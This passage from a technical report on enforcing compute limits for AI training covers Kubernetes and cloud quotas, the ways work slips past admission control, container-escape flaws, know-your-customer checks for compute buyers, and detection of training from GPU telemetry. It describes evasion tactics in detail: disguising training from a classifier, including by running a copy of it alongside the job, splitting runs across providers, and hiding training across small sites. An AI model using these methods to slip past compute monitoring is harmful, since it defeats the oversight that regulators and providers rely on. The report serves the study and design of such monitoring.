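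That last step is not enough, because changing a quota has no effect on pods that already exist. A job on 512 GPUs uses up a budget of 100,000 GPU-hours in a little over eight days. If the controller then cuts the quota but the job runs for ten more days, the job uses another 123,000 GPU-hours. The controller would also have to delete the team's running pods, and do so reliably even after a crash or a gap in its own data.

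### Many clusters, no common total

Every Kubernetes cluster has its own API server and database. A ResourceQuota covers one namespace in one cluster. Kueue's limits can cover several namespaces, but only within one cluster, because Kueue's *Concepts* and *Cohort* define the ClusterQueue and the cohort as objects of a single cluster. If a company gives a team 512 GPUs in each of five clusters, the team has 2,560 GPUs, but no quota in any of the clusters records that total.

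Adding up usage across clusters afterwards is hard. Kubernetes has no user accounts of its own and takes usernames from each cluster's login system, so the same person may have different names in two clusters. Namespaces called "team-a" in two clusters may also belong to different teams. Someone has to maintain a list of all the clusters and a separate table that links names to people or projects.

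Kueue's MultiKueue feature can send jobs from a main cluster to others. A quota on the main cluster could then act as a shared limit on all jobs that pass through it. The quota would not cover jobs that users submit directly to the other clusters, so an administrator would have to block direct submission on each one.

Running two schedulers on one machine creates the same problem on a smaller scale. At Isambard-AI, Slurm's job history would show no user jobs on the nodes set aside for Kubernetes, however busy their GPUs were. Watson and colleagues note that even Slinky, SchedMD and NVIDIA's project to integrate the two systems, complicates keeping consistent accounts across both. A verifier with a complete export from one scheduler could still miss part of the machine's work.

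### Work that admission control does not see

Admission control examines requests to the API server, but the Kubernetes documentation describes several other ways to start a program on a node. For example, the kubelet starts any "static" pod described in a certain directory on its node. If admission control rejects the pod, the kubelet does not register it with the API server but still runs it. Someone can also hide the pod from the API server by giving it an invalid namespace name. With enough privileges on the node, a hidden pod could open the GPU device files directly and use chips that the scheduler lists as free.

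The kubelet also has its own interface for running commands inside existing containers, which neither admission control nor the cluster's audit log covers. Someone could use it to turn a job that passed a rule about its type of work into a different job, though the GPU count would stay correct. Anyone with direct write access to etcd can create new workloads without an admission check, and any client certificate that etcd accepts gives full access to its data.

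Ordinary tenants should have none of this access unless they break out of a container or an administrator grants them too many permissions, but the operator's staff have access to nodes and certificates as part of their work.

Administrators seldom need such tricks, because Kubernetes lets them change limits openly. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* lists the standard roles. A person with the "admin" role in a namespace can change most things there, but not its resource quota, so a team leader with this role cannot raise the team's limit. The "cluster-admin" role allows any action on any object, including raising a quota, deleting an admission policy or removing Kueue. Members of the built-in group system:masters skip the permission checks entirely, and Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that removing their role bindings does not take this power away.

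A recent feature restricts even these administrators. *Admission Policies That Can't Be Deleted* (Kubernetes, 2026) explains that ordinary admission policies cannot protect themselves, because the API server does not apply them to changes to admission policies. Since version 1.36, administrators can instead store policies as files on the machine that runs the API server. Nobody can delete these files through the API. The policies in them can forbid changes to other policies, and could also forbid changes to a ResourceQuota. The feature reached beta in version 1.37.

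The protection depends on who controls the machine that runs the API server. Many cloud companies run the API server for their customers and give them the cluster-admin role. These companies could store a GPU cap in a file that customers cannot edit. However, a customer with full control of its own nodes could still start programs there without going through the API server. An operator that runs its own API server can edit the file, and the server loads the new version without a restart.

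## Cloud account quotas and isolation between tenants

Slurm and Kubernetes divide up machines that someone has already obtained. On a public cloud, the provider first decides how many machines each customer account may obtain. An account has a payment method, a history of use and often an identity the provider has checked.

### From a zero quota to a running GPU

Suppose a startup opens an AWS account and wants to rent a server with eight B200 GPUs. AWS sets a separate quota for each family of servers in each region (a group of data centers in one area), counted in virtual processors (vCPUs) rather than GPUs. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists a default quota of zero for the P family, which includes the B200 servers. With that default, the startup's first attempt to launch one fails.

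The server has 192 vCPUs, so the startup requests a quota of 192. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* advises customers to state which servers they want and whether they will run them all at once. AWS reviews the request and may open a support case. It can then approve the request, refuse it or grant part of it, and an increase may take a couple of days. The startup would need a separate request to rent the same server in another region.

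A vCPU quota is a poor measure of AI compute. A quota of 192 vCPUs covers either one server with eight B200 GPUs or two older servers with eight A100s each, and a customer could switch between them without another quota request. The eight B200s are more than three times as fast as the sixteen A100s in dense 16-bit arithmetic. Like other capacity limits, the quota also doesn't restrict how long a server runs.

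Google Cloud counts GPUs directly, with a quota for each model in each region. New accounts also have a global quota covering all GPUs in all regions. A customer with a quota of 16 H100s in each of three regions but a global quota of 16 can run only 16 in total. Google offers no standard quota for the H200 and newer NVIDIA data-center chips. To use them, customers need a quota for capacity they have committed to pay for, or for cheaper machines that Google can take back. A quota does not guarantee that a GPU will be available.

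Providers decide on quota increases for commercial reasons. Google Cloud's *How to request more project quota* mentions a customer's past usage and any penalties for abuse. Google Cloud keeps the criteria for its automated reviews secret so that customers cannot manipulate them. Harmless users sometimes fail these reviews. In *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey*, a student with a verified identity and a paid account describes failing to get a single T4, a small GPU from 2018. A regulator that wanted to enforce a legal limit through account quotas would have to give providers new criteria, because the existing ones serve commercial purposes.

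Customers can also reserve capacity. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* describes reservations of up to 64 GPU servers for a fixed period, starting up to eight weeks ahead. These servers do not count toward the ordinary quota, but AWS limits a customer to 256 of them on any date across all the accounts it manages together as an "organization". With eight GPUs per server, that is 2,048 GPUs. If they were H100s running at 40% utilisation, they would take almost four years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

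AWS shuts the servers down when the reservation ends, so a reservation limits the total GPU-hours a customer can use as well as the number of GPUs available at once. For example, 64 eight-GPU servers reserved for 14 days can supply at most about 172,000 GPU-hours. But the customer can make another reservation afterwards, and AWS sets no lifetime limit on how much it will sell them.

A provider can also suspend a customer altogether at any time. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, consider this an advantage of cloud access over chip exports, because a government cannot recall a chip once a company has exported it.

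### What tenants share

A quota limits a tenant only if the tenant cannot reach machines outside its own account. If a tenant breaks into another tenant's machine, the provider bills the victim for the work. The intruder could also use the victim's credentials to rent more machines, which would use up the victim's quota. An intruder who controls the underlying server or the control plane may be able to run programs that do not appear on any tenant's bill.

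Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, found such a weakness in Microsoft's Azure Container Instances in 2021. According to the team's *Finding Azurescape*, a malicious customer could have run code in other customers' containers and possibly used Microsoft's infrastructure to mine cryptocurrency.

Providers have several ways to keep tenants apart, and often combine them. Each leaves the tenants sharing something.

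| Method | What a tenant has to itself | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Files and processes | The server's operating-system kernel and GPU driver |
| Virtual machine | An operating system and, often, whole GPUs | The hypervisor and the server's other hardware |
| GPU partition | Part of a GPU's cores, cache and memory | The rest of the GPU and, if tenants use containers, its driver |
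| Dedicated server | All the chips in one server | The provider's network and control plane |

Containers give the weakest protection of the four because the kernel is large and every program on the server uses it. A tenant in a virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. A dedicated server has no other tenants, but its provider still needs a way to start it, wipe it and connect it to the network. AWS uses separate hardware, the Nitro System, for much of this work.

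NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can split an A100 into as many as seven parts, each with its own cores, cache and memory, according to *Flex-MIG* (2025). But *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) reports that the parts still share a cache that the GPU uses to look up memory addresses. *PAGE404* (2026) presents an attack that needs no administrator rights and works between tenants who have separate partitions and containers but use the same driver. Such attacks can threaten a tenant's secrets, but they matter little for limits on large training runs, which use whole GPUs.

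Hardware faults can also undermine the software that runs on top of the hardware. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUThor, an attack that flips stored bits in a GPU's memory by repeatedly accessing it in certain patterns. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that an ordinary GPU program used the attack to gain root access to the host computer on four models of workstation card, even with error correction on. None of the four is a data-center GPU like the H100. NVIDIA responded with security guidance, which OSG (2026) passed on to research computing sites.

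### Two flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Many cloud services that run customers' containers on GPUs use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects each container to the GPU driver on its server. Part of the toolkit runs with full rights on the server while it prepares a container. The security company Wiz disclosed serious flaws in the toolkit in 2024 and 2025.

The 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious container could exploit the preparation step to gain root access to the server. On a shared server, a customer could then have read, stolen or altered every other customer's data and models. Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a security bulletin two months later. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, but each operator had to install it on its own servers or, if it could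 not upgrade immediately, switch off the vulnerable feature.

Wiz's researchers had tested the earlier flaw on commercial services, as Ben-Sasson and Riancho describe in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*. At Paperspace, the GPU service of the cloud company DigitalOcean, they escaped from their own container and found Kubernetes credentials on the server, which let them list more than 700 nodes and reach other customers' models, source code and passwords. At Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, they found the password to a central database through which they could have read or interfered with other customers' requests. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, summarizing Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), reports that the same flaw gave them no access to other tenants at Azure Container Instances. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2, and the researchers worked with the security teams of NVIDIA,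 Replicate and DigitalOcean on the fixes.

The damage from the flaw depended on what an intruder could reach from the server. Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend that providers never rely on containers without a virtual machine or a similar barrier around them.

The researchers demonstrated access to data and credentials, not free use of GPUs. But someone with root access to a GPU server can run programs on its GPUs without submitting a job. A thief would struggle to train a very large model this way, because the run would occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks and the customers paying for them would notice. Lower limits are easier to evade, since a thief might find enough idle machines at a large provider to reach the threshold of 10^23 operations that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models.

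### Many accounts, one buyer

To limit a buyer's compute, a cloud provider has to know who is behind each account, because a buyer that wants more than its quota can usually open a second account instead of breaking into anything. Google Cloud grants most quota increases per project, and one company can have many projects. AWS's cap of 256 reserved servers covers all the accounts in an organization, but not an account the buyer opens separately, perhaps in a subsidiary's name.

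Banks have the same problem with money laundering. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require them to identify their clients, watch for unusual activity and report it. Microsoft called for something similar in AI, and Egan and Heim later worked out a detailed scheme for US compute providers.

Their scheme would apply only to customers whose total compute reaches a threshold, which they suggested initially setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and the identity of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it. It would ask what the compute is for and whether the customer plans to sublet it, and check the answers against government registries. It would also tell the government about high-risk customers, such as companies under US export restrictions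 or with unexplained funding.

A provider cannot know in advance how much compute a customer will use. Egan and Heim therefore propose that the provider issue warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reaches the threshold without passing the checks. They expect cutoffs to be rare, because a customer who needs thousands of connected GPUs usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff first.

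One objection is that KYC is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on all their work against financial crime in 2022. They reply that the compute scheme would affect few customers, mostly at large providers that can afford the checks. This was more convincing in 2023, when only a handful of models had used as much compute as GPT-4. Egan and Heim expected that number to grow and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, although raising it would leave more powerful models unchecked.

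A second objection is privacy, since AI companies put valuable code and data on rented machines and many would object to the provider inspecting that material. Under the proposal, the provider would use only identity documents and information it already has, such as chip-hours and the type of cluster ordered, so it could not reliably confirm what the customer says the compute is for. KYC is therefore much better suited to limiting how much compute a company uses than to banning a particular kind of work.

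Buyers can also hide behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to disclose their owners to the government, due to take effect in January 2024, would reduce this risk. In March 2025, however, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Egan and Heim also suggested that government investigators spot-check the few buyers of very large amounts of compute, which does not depend on the disclosure rule.

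Even an honest provider sees only its own customers. To find a buyer who uses several providers, competitors would have to compare customer lists, which US antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest.

US policy has so far concentrated on foreign customers. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, told providers to identify foreign customers and report when they trained highly capable models, but Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers. An export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to certain foreign companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers companies that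 are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Providers therefore need to know who owns a customer to tell whether they need a license.

All these checks work only if providers carry them out. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports from other banks rose sharply. Egan and Heim therefore want substantial penalties and rewards for whistleblowers. They also suggest extending the scheme to technology companies that use their own compute, though these companies would have to report on themselves.

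## What a provider can learn about a customer's workload

A provider can use identity checks to learn who is renting its GPUs. To limit the type or total size of training, it also needs to know what the customer does with the GPUs. A customer with 10,000 GPUs may be training a model or running a finished one for its users (inference).

### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers. As securers, they protect customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they record who used which machines, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to its developer. As verifiers, they compare what customers declare with what the machines did. As enforcers, they slow down or stop a workload, or close the account. Verification by a provider covers only its customers, so someone else still has to check the provider.

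Providers already keep records and close accounts, so doing both to enforce compute limits would require little new technology. Their security is usually good enough to stop opportunistic thieves but not government-backed hackers. It is harder for providers to verify a developer's claims, such as that it trained several small models rather than one large one, because they have to do so without reading the developer's code or data.

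### Bills, network traffic and power

Providers already collect much of the data they would need, to bill customers and keep clusters running.

| Data | What a provider can infer | How a customer could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all, except by using another account or provider |
| Traffic between nodes | Which nodes are working on the same job | Change the pattern, probably at a cost in speed |
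| Traffic to and from the internet | Whether outside users or other clusters are involved | Add fake traffic |
| Power draw | When the chips are working, and roughly how hard | Vary the load, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Activity counters on the chips | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Alter the job, probably at a cost in speed |

A provider can start with the customer's bill, because very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Network traffic can then narrow the estimate of how much compute a single training run could have used. If a customer rents 30,000 identical GPUs for a month, and the GPUs form three groups of 10,000 that exchange no data with each other, no single run could have used more than a third of the compute the customer rented.

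A provider can convert GPU-hours into operations with less uncertainty if it measures utilisation with the chips' activity counters instead of assuming it. Power draw is a less precise indicator because it does not rise in proportion to the operations performed.

Workload classification means working out what type of job a customer is running. In 2024, a frontier training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular exchanges between nodes and little internet traffic. Heim and colleagues argued that providers could recognise such runs, citing classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy. They also warned that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*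 (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) listed reliable classification as unsolved, especially when customers try to defeat it.

### A test with disguised training

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether workloads can still be classified when they are deliberately disguised. It uses nine readings available from NVIDIA's management software: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the chip and the memory, and the data entering and leaving the GPU. Taking these readings once a second does not noticeably slow the job, and the readings do not include the model or its data.

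The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. In 867 runs they trained a model, and in 421 of those they disguised the training. Another 352 runs were inference, and the remaining 185 included cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and physics simulations. They divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not.

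The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the windows from training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. The test included disguised runs, but the classifier had usually been trained on similar disguises.

Training is hard to hide because, after processing its data, a model must also compute how to adjust each of its parameters. This step, the backward pass, takes about twice as much computation as processing the data, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. A provider does not know how much text a customer has processed, though, so it cannot rely on total energy alone. Rahman and Tajdari also found that 101 of 286 non-training configurations had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training. The classifier therefore needs patterns over time as well as averages.

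Over five rounds, the two researchers invented disguises and then retrained the classifier on them, producing 20 families of disguise in total. Once the classifier had trained on a family, it detected that family every time. To estimate how well it would detect a new family, the researchers left each one out of training in turn. The average detection rate across the 20 families was then 92.2%, and the rate for five of them was below 90%.

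| Disguise left out of the classifier's training | Average detection |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a few parameters amid much inference, with knowledge of the classifier | 42.6% |
| Training with the GPU deliberately underused | 59.1% |
| Using a feedback loop to control how busy the GPU looks | 80.4% |
| Mixing training with 2 to 20 times as much inference | 87.3% |
| Training all parameters amid much inference, with knowledge of the classifier | 87.4% |

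In the two families that assume knowledge of the classifier, the evader can study an earlier version of it. One tactic was to run a copy of the classifier alongside the job and switch to other work whenever the copy began to label the job suspicious. Such tactics evaded the fourth-round classifier up to 94% of the time, until the researchers retrained it.

Rahman and Tajdari describe this level of access as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from a regulator. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that such access would be normal under a treaty because rival states would each insist on inspecting the detector. It suggests publishing the method but keeping the measurement times secret. A commercial provider that monitors its own customers can more easily keep its classifier private.

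The lowest score was for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) with LoRA, a method that changes few parameters. That low score matters less for a limit on very large runs than for a ban on a particular kind of training. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of training in all four families that spread the work over several GPUs, even when it had not seen the disguise before. But no test used more than eight GPUs or more than one machine. The researchers expect larger runs to be easier to recognise because of their network traffic, but they have not tested this. They also did not test disguises written in custom low-level GPU code, or inference services with many simultaneous users. A large provider would have to tell many such services apart from training.

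### False alarms across a large fleet

A false-positive rate of 3.06% is a problem at scale. A GPU that runs all day produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. If none of them contains training, the classifier would still flag about 88. Across 10,000 such GPUs, that is about 880,000 false alarms a day.

A provider would therefore combine the windows to classify each job as a whole. This removes most errors if they occur at random, but an inference job that resembles training in one window may well resemble it all day. Suppose, then, that the error rates per job are the same as those per window, and that customers declare 10,000 jobs as something other than training, ten of them falsely.

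- The classifier finds about ten of the ten hidden training jobs (98.9%).
- It also flags about 306 of the 9,990 honest jobs (3.06%).
- Of 316 flagged jobs, about 3% are hidden training.

Now suppose the provider first uses its billing data to select the 200 largest jobs, and all ten hidden training jobs are among them. The classifier flags about six of the 190 other jobs, so ten of about 16 alarms are real. A provider could investigate that many customers. It can ignore small jobs when enforcing a limit on large training runs, but not when enforcing a ban on a type of training that needs little compute.

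The provider can also change how confident the classifier must be before it flags a job. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to prefer a low threshold, which misses little training, and providers to prefer a higher one, which rarely accuses paying customers. If the provider chooses the threshold, it has a commercial reason to accept missing some training.

### Splitting a run across providers

A customer can also avoid a threshold by splitting a large workload into parts that each stay below it. This is called structuring, after the practice of dividing a bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three versions. A developer can train a model at one provider, save it and continue at the next. It can train at several providers at the same time and merge the results at intervals. Or it can disguise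 training as another kind of work.

One proposed way to detect work split among providers is to add up each customer's jobs across them. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, providers would start watching for jobs at about 10^24. A developer that performed 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three providers would stay below the legal threshold at each, but the combined reports would total 1.2 × 10^26.

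Seferis and Fist also want to limit the rate of computing, so that nobody could train a frontier model unnoticed in less than three or four years. By then, they argue, the model would be out of date. For a training run of 10^26 operations and a three-year minimum, this means inspecting any customer that keeps more than about 2,700 H100s running at 40% utilisation.

The proposal assumes that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, that they know who their customers are, and that they share reports with each other or with a regulator. It also assumes that they can recognise possible training. Seferis and Fist argue that customers cannot prevent this through disguise, because they can add fake work to a job but cannot remove the operations that training requires, so a large training run will always look large.

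But a large inference service can exceed the same limits as a training run. Under Seferis and Fist's rules, a job that exceeds the limit on total operations, speed or network bandwidth counts as at least potential training, so a company with a popular chatbot would face regular inspections. They accept this because few customers are that big. The alternative is for each provider to classify jobs well enough to tell inference from training. Rahman and Tajdari also see a need for reliable classification, because adding up the reports no longer catches structuring if tenants can disguise training from their own provider.

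Training at several providers at once used to be impractical because the parts of a run had to exchange huge amounts of data after every step. Newer methods exchange much less. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Seferis and Fist thought that providers would still notice such exchanges at frontier scale, but they said their method would fail in one case, when training needs almost no communication. In that case, each provider would see an ordinary, legal training job, and only the customer's identity would connect it to the others.

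### Training spread over many small sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer that avoids cloud providers and hides its own hardware at many small sites. The developer uses DiLoCo, a family of methods in which each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then combine their changes and continue from the result. In the largest runs, each copy is too big for one site, so a pair of sites shares it.

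Scher and colleagues proposed a treaty in 2025 that would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman considers a developer that keeps every site below that limit. He assumes that the sites have ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data center. He also assumes that the developer has up to two years, as much training data as it needs and no serious delays from broken machines. The table shows the cheapest configurations that Rahman found for three thresholds.

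| Target in operations | Where the threshold comes from | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Quality equivalent to an efficient run in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Proposed treaty | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column is lower than the target because each site has little memory, so the developer must train a smaller model for much longer than is efficient. At 10^26 operations, the developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model about as good as one that a data center could train with a fifth of the compute. Splitting the run also wastes some compute because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. The targets already allow for this loss, so the chips would perform more operations than the first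 column shows.

Rahman concludes that developers could exceed existing and proposed training thresholds without owning any cluster large enough to register. The evidence for this is much stronger for the smallest run than for the largest. The biggest real run of this kind in the study, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the lowest threshold. The efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extends them to up to 250 times that number.

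The study also found that the treaty proposal defines a cluster by its computing speed but not its memory. A developer could therefore put 50 older A100 chips at one site, with three times the memory of 16 H100s, and stay below the limit. Rahman recommends also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would raise the cost of a hidden training run of 10^25 operations by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

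Monitoring internet traffic would help little, because each site needs less than 40 megabits per second and can vary its traffic pattern. Rahman considers a registry of chips, rewards for whistleblowers, financial investigations and surprise inspections more promising. Hundreds of sites need many staff, any of whom might report the operation. Rahman's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), promotes a treaty of this kind. It argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that such methods together would very probably expose the operation.

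### Who has to be honest

Each of these methods can work against a dishonest customer or developer, but each relies on someone else's honesty.

| Method | Whose honesty it relies on |
|---|---|
| Bills, network traffic and power records | The provider that collects them |
| Classifying jobs from GPU readings | The provider, unless protected hardware takes and signs the readings |
| Adding up a customer's jobs across providers | Every large provider, and whoever combines their reports |
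| Finding hidden sites | Chip sellers and registry staff, or an insider willing to report |

Providers have less reason to report honestly when they profit from a customer's success. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when they are the same firm or close partners. They suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such cases.

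An operator with full control of its software could also feed the classifier false readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead used sensors outside the chip to identify training, and an inspector could own those sensors.

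## How the AWS Nitro System separates control from the customer's server

A provider can put its controls out of a customer's reach by running them on hardware that the customer's programs never touch. AWS does this with the Nitro System, a set of circuit boards, chips and software built into the servers of EC2, its machine rental service. AWS calls a rented machine an instance, whether it is virtual or a whole physical server. According to AWS (2024), every EC2 instance launched since the beginning of 2018 uses Nitro.

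### Management software on the customer's processors

Before Nitro, the software that managed an EC2 server ran on the same processors as the customers' programs. AWS used the Xen hypervisor. A hypervisor lets a virtual machine run most instructions directly on the processor and intervenes only for sensitive ones, such as a change to the processor's control settings. The hypervisor needs other programs to give each virtual machine a disk and a network connection. AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer* explains that early EC2 servers ran these programs in dom0, a privileged virtual machine with its own copy of Linux.

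Under this arrangement, the hypervisor and management software took up as much as 30% of an instance's resources, according to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020), a post on the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer. The arrangement was also hard to secure, because an administrator of a typical hypervisor can change any part of the system. AWS could not remove the hypervisor and rent out the whole server, since it would have lost its means of managing the machine.

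AWS began designing a replacement in 2012 and moved dom0's work onto separate cards one function at a time, starting with networking in 2013 and network storage in 2014. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* dates the end of dom0 to 2017, when AWS introduced its C5 servers with a small new hypervisor.

### Separate computers inside the server

A Nitro server has a main board, which holds the ordinary processors, and one or more Nitro Cards. Each card is a small computer with a chip that AWS designed and software that AWS maintains. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the cards as physically separate from the main board, although they usually sit in the same case and share its power supply. Customers' programs do not run on the cards.

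The primary card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and EC2's control plane. It checks who sent each command and whether the sender is authorized to give it, and it logs every action. Each control plane service may send only the commands it needs. The Controller is also the server's root of trust, which means every later security check assumes it has not been compromised. It stores the firmware (built-in software) for the rest of the server on an encrypted drive.

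Other cards connect the server to the network and storage. They can encrypt the data that passes through them, and they store the keys in their own memory, where neither the customer's programs nor AWS staff can read them.

The Nitro Security Chip, on the main board, gives the Controller control over that board. It intercepts every attempt to write to the components that store the board's firmware. It also controls the main processors' reset pins, which are electrical contacts that can keep a processor from starting.

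The Nitro Hypervisor divides the main board's processors and memory among virtual machines and assigns GPUs to them. It has no networking software and no way to log in. Because the cards do most of the work that dom0 used to do, AWS can also run a server without a hypervisor.

### From power-on to a running instance

When a server powers on, the Controller starts first, while the Security Chip holds the main processors in reset. The Controller first runs code that the manufacturer built permanently into its chip, then checks its later software before running it. If it detects a change, the keys to the remaining data stay locked and AWS takes the server out of service.

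Otherwise, the Controller checks the main board's firmware, including that of the baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to restart a server remotely. The Security Chip releases the processors only after this check. If the server is to run virtual machines, the Controller supplies the hypervisor on a read-only boot drive, so the server always starts from a copy that AWS has approved.

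Suppose AWS has now granted the startup in the earlier example a quota of 192 vCPUs, and the startup launches its server with eight B200 GPUs.

1. EC2's control plane checks the account's quota and chooses a physical server.
2. The control plane sends a launch command to that server's Controller, which checks the sender's authority and logs the command.
3. The Controller passes instructions to the hypervisor, which sets aside processors and memory and assigns the eight GPUs.
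4. The cards connect the instance to its network and storage. WWT, a reseller of AWS services, describes how the storage card announces a new volume as if someone had just plugged in a disk.

The quota check happens in the first step, outside Nitro. The Controller checks the sender of the command. If a fault in the control plane approved a hundred servers for an account with a quota of one, the hundred Controllers would receive properly authorised commands and carry them out. Nitro makes it very hard for a tenant to interfere with AWS's decisions about the tenant's server, but ordinary cloud software makes those decisions.

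### Passive communication and bare metal

AWS designed Nitro so that, during normal operation, its components never initiate communication with the layer above them. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller, and the Controller waits for commands from the control plane. The control plane also regularly collects usage measurements and logs from the Controller, so the Controller doesn't need to initiate sending them.

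This makes an intrusion easier to detect. If a tenant broke out of its virtual machine and took over the hypervisor, it could probably use the other processors and GPUs on that server. To go further, it would have to initiate contact with the cards, which the hypervisor never does in normal operation. AWS states that the system would very probably block the attempt and raise an alarm. The tenant would also have to break into the Controller to alter the record of when AWS started and stopped the instance, whereas on a Slurm cluster full rights on the head node would be enough to alter such a record.

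The same separation lets AWS keep control of a bare-metal server in a way the customer's software cannot prevent. The server has no Nitro Hypervisor to receive commands, so the Controller starts, stops and resets the main board through the Security Chip and a private connection to the BMC. The Security Chip also stops the main processors from rewriting the board's firmware, so a customer cannot leave altered firmware for the next customer.

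AWS uses a similar method to control computers it did not design. For the Macs it rents to customers, it puts a Mac Mini and a Nitro Controller in one metal enclosure and connects them through a Thunderbolt port.

### Which compute limits Nitro could enforce

Nitro gives AWS reliable ways to carry out a decision about a tenant's machine. Whether AWS could use them to enforce a particular compute limit depends on the quantity being limited.

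| Limit on a tenant | How AWS could enforce it | What AWS would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of instances | Refuse to launch more, and assign each virtual machine only its share of a server | A correct quota for each customer |
| Total GPU-hours | Stop the instances when the allowance runs out | A running total, kept in the control plane |
| Connections between servers | Refuse or cut connections at the network cards | A rule about which servers may work together |
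| Operations performed | Only indirectly, through a cap on GPU-hours | Measurements of what the GPUs did |
| Purpose of the work | Only by stopping an instance after someone else has identified the work | Knowledge of the customer's code and data |

AWS already stops machines on a schedule when a customer's reservation of GPU servers ends. AWS's service terms, last updated in May 2026, allow it to terminate instances without notice during the last 30 minutes of such a reservation and to prevent new launches. They also allow it to terminate or replace any EC2 machine because of a failure, retirement or "other AWS requirements". A regulator could require AWS to use the same mechanism when a customer reaches a legal limit.

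Cutting connections between servers could restrict large training runs, but it would not separate the GPUs within one server or within one rack of NVIDIA's GB200 design. Those GPUs exchange data over NVIDIA's own links, which bypass the network cards.

Nitro does not count the operations a GPU performs. If the startup keeps its server for 30 days, it uses 5,760 GPU-hours. The server performs about 1.9 × 10^22 operations in that time if the startup trains at 40% utilisation in dense 16-bit arithmetic, and almost none if it sits idle. The start and stop records are the same in both cases. The standard measurements mentioned in AWS's terms are processor utilisation, data transfer and disk use, which may help distinguish the two cases but do not give the number of operations. NVIDIA's management software, which Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training, normally runs in the customer's own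 operating system on an EC2 instance, where AWS has no access.

AWS gave up that access to protect its customers' data. Like identity checks, Nitro is therefore better suited to limiting how much compute a tenant uses than what kind of work it runs.

### What AWS promises about its own staff

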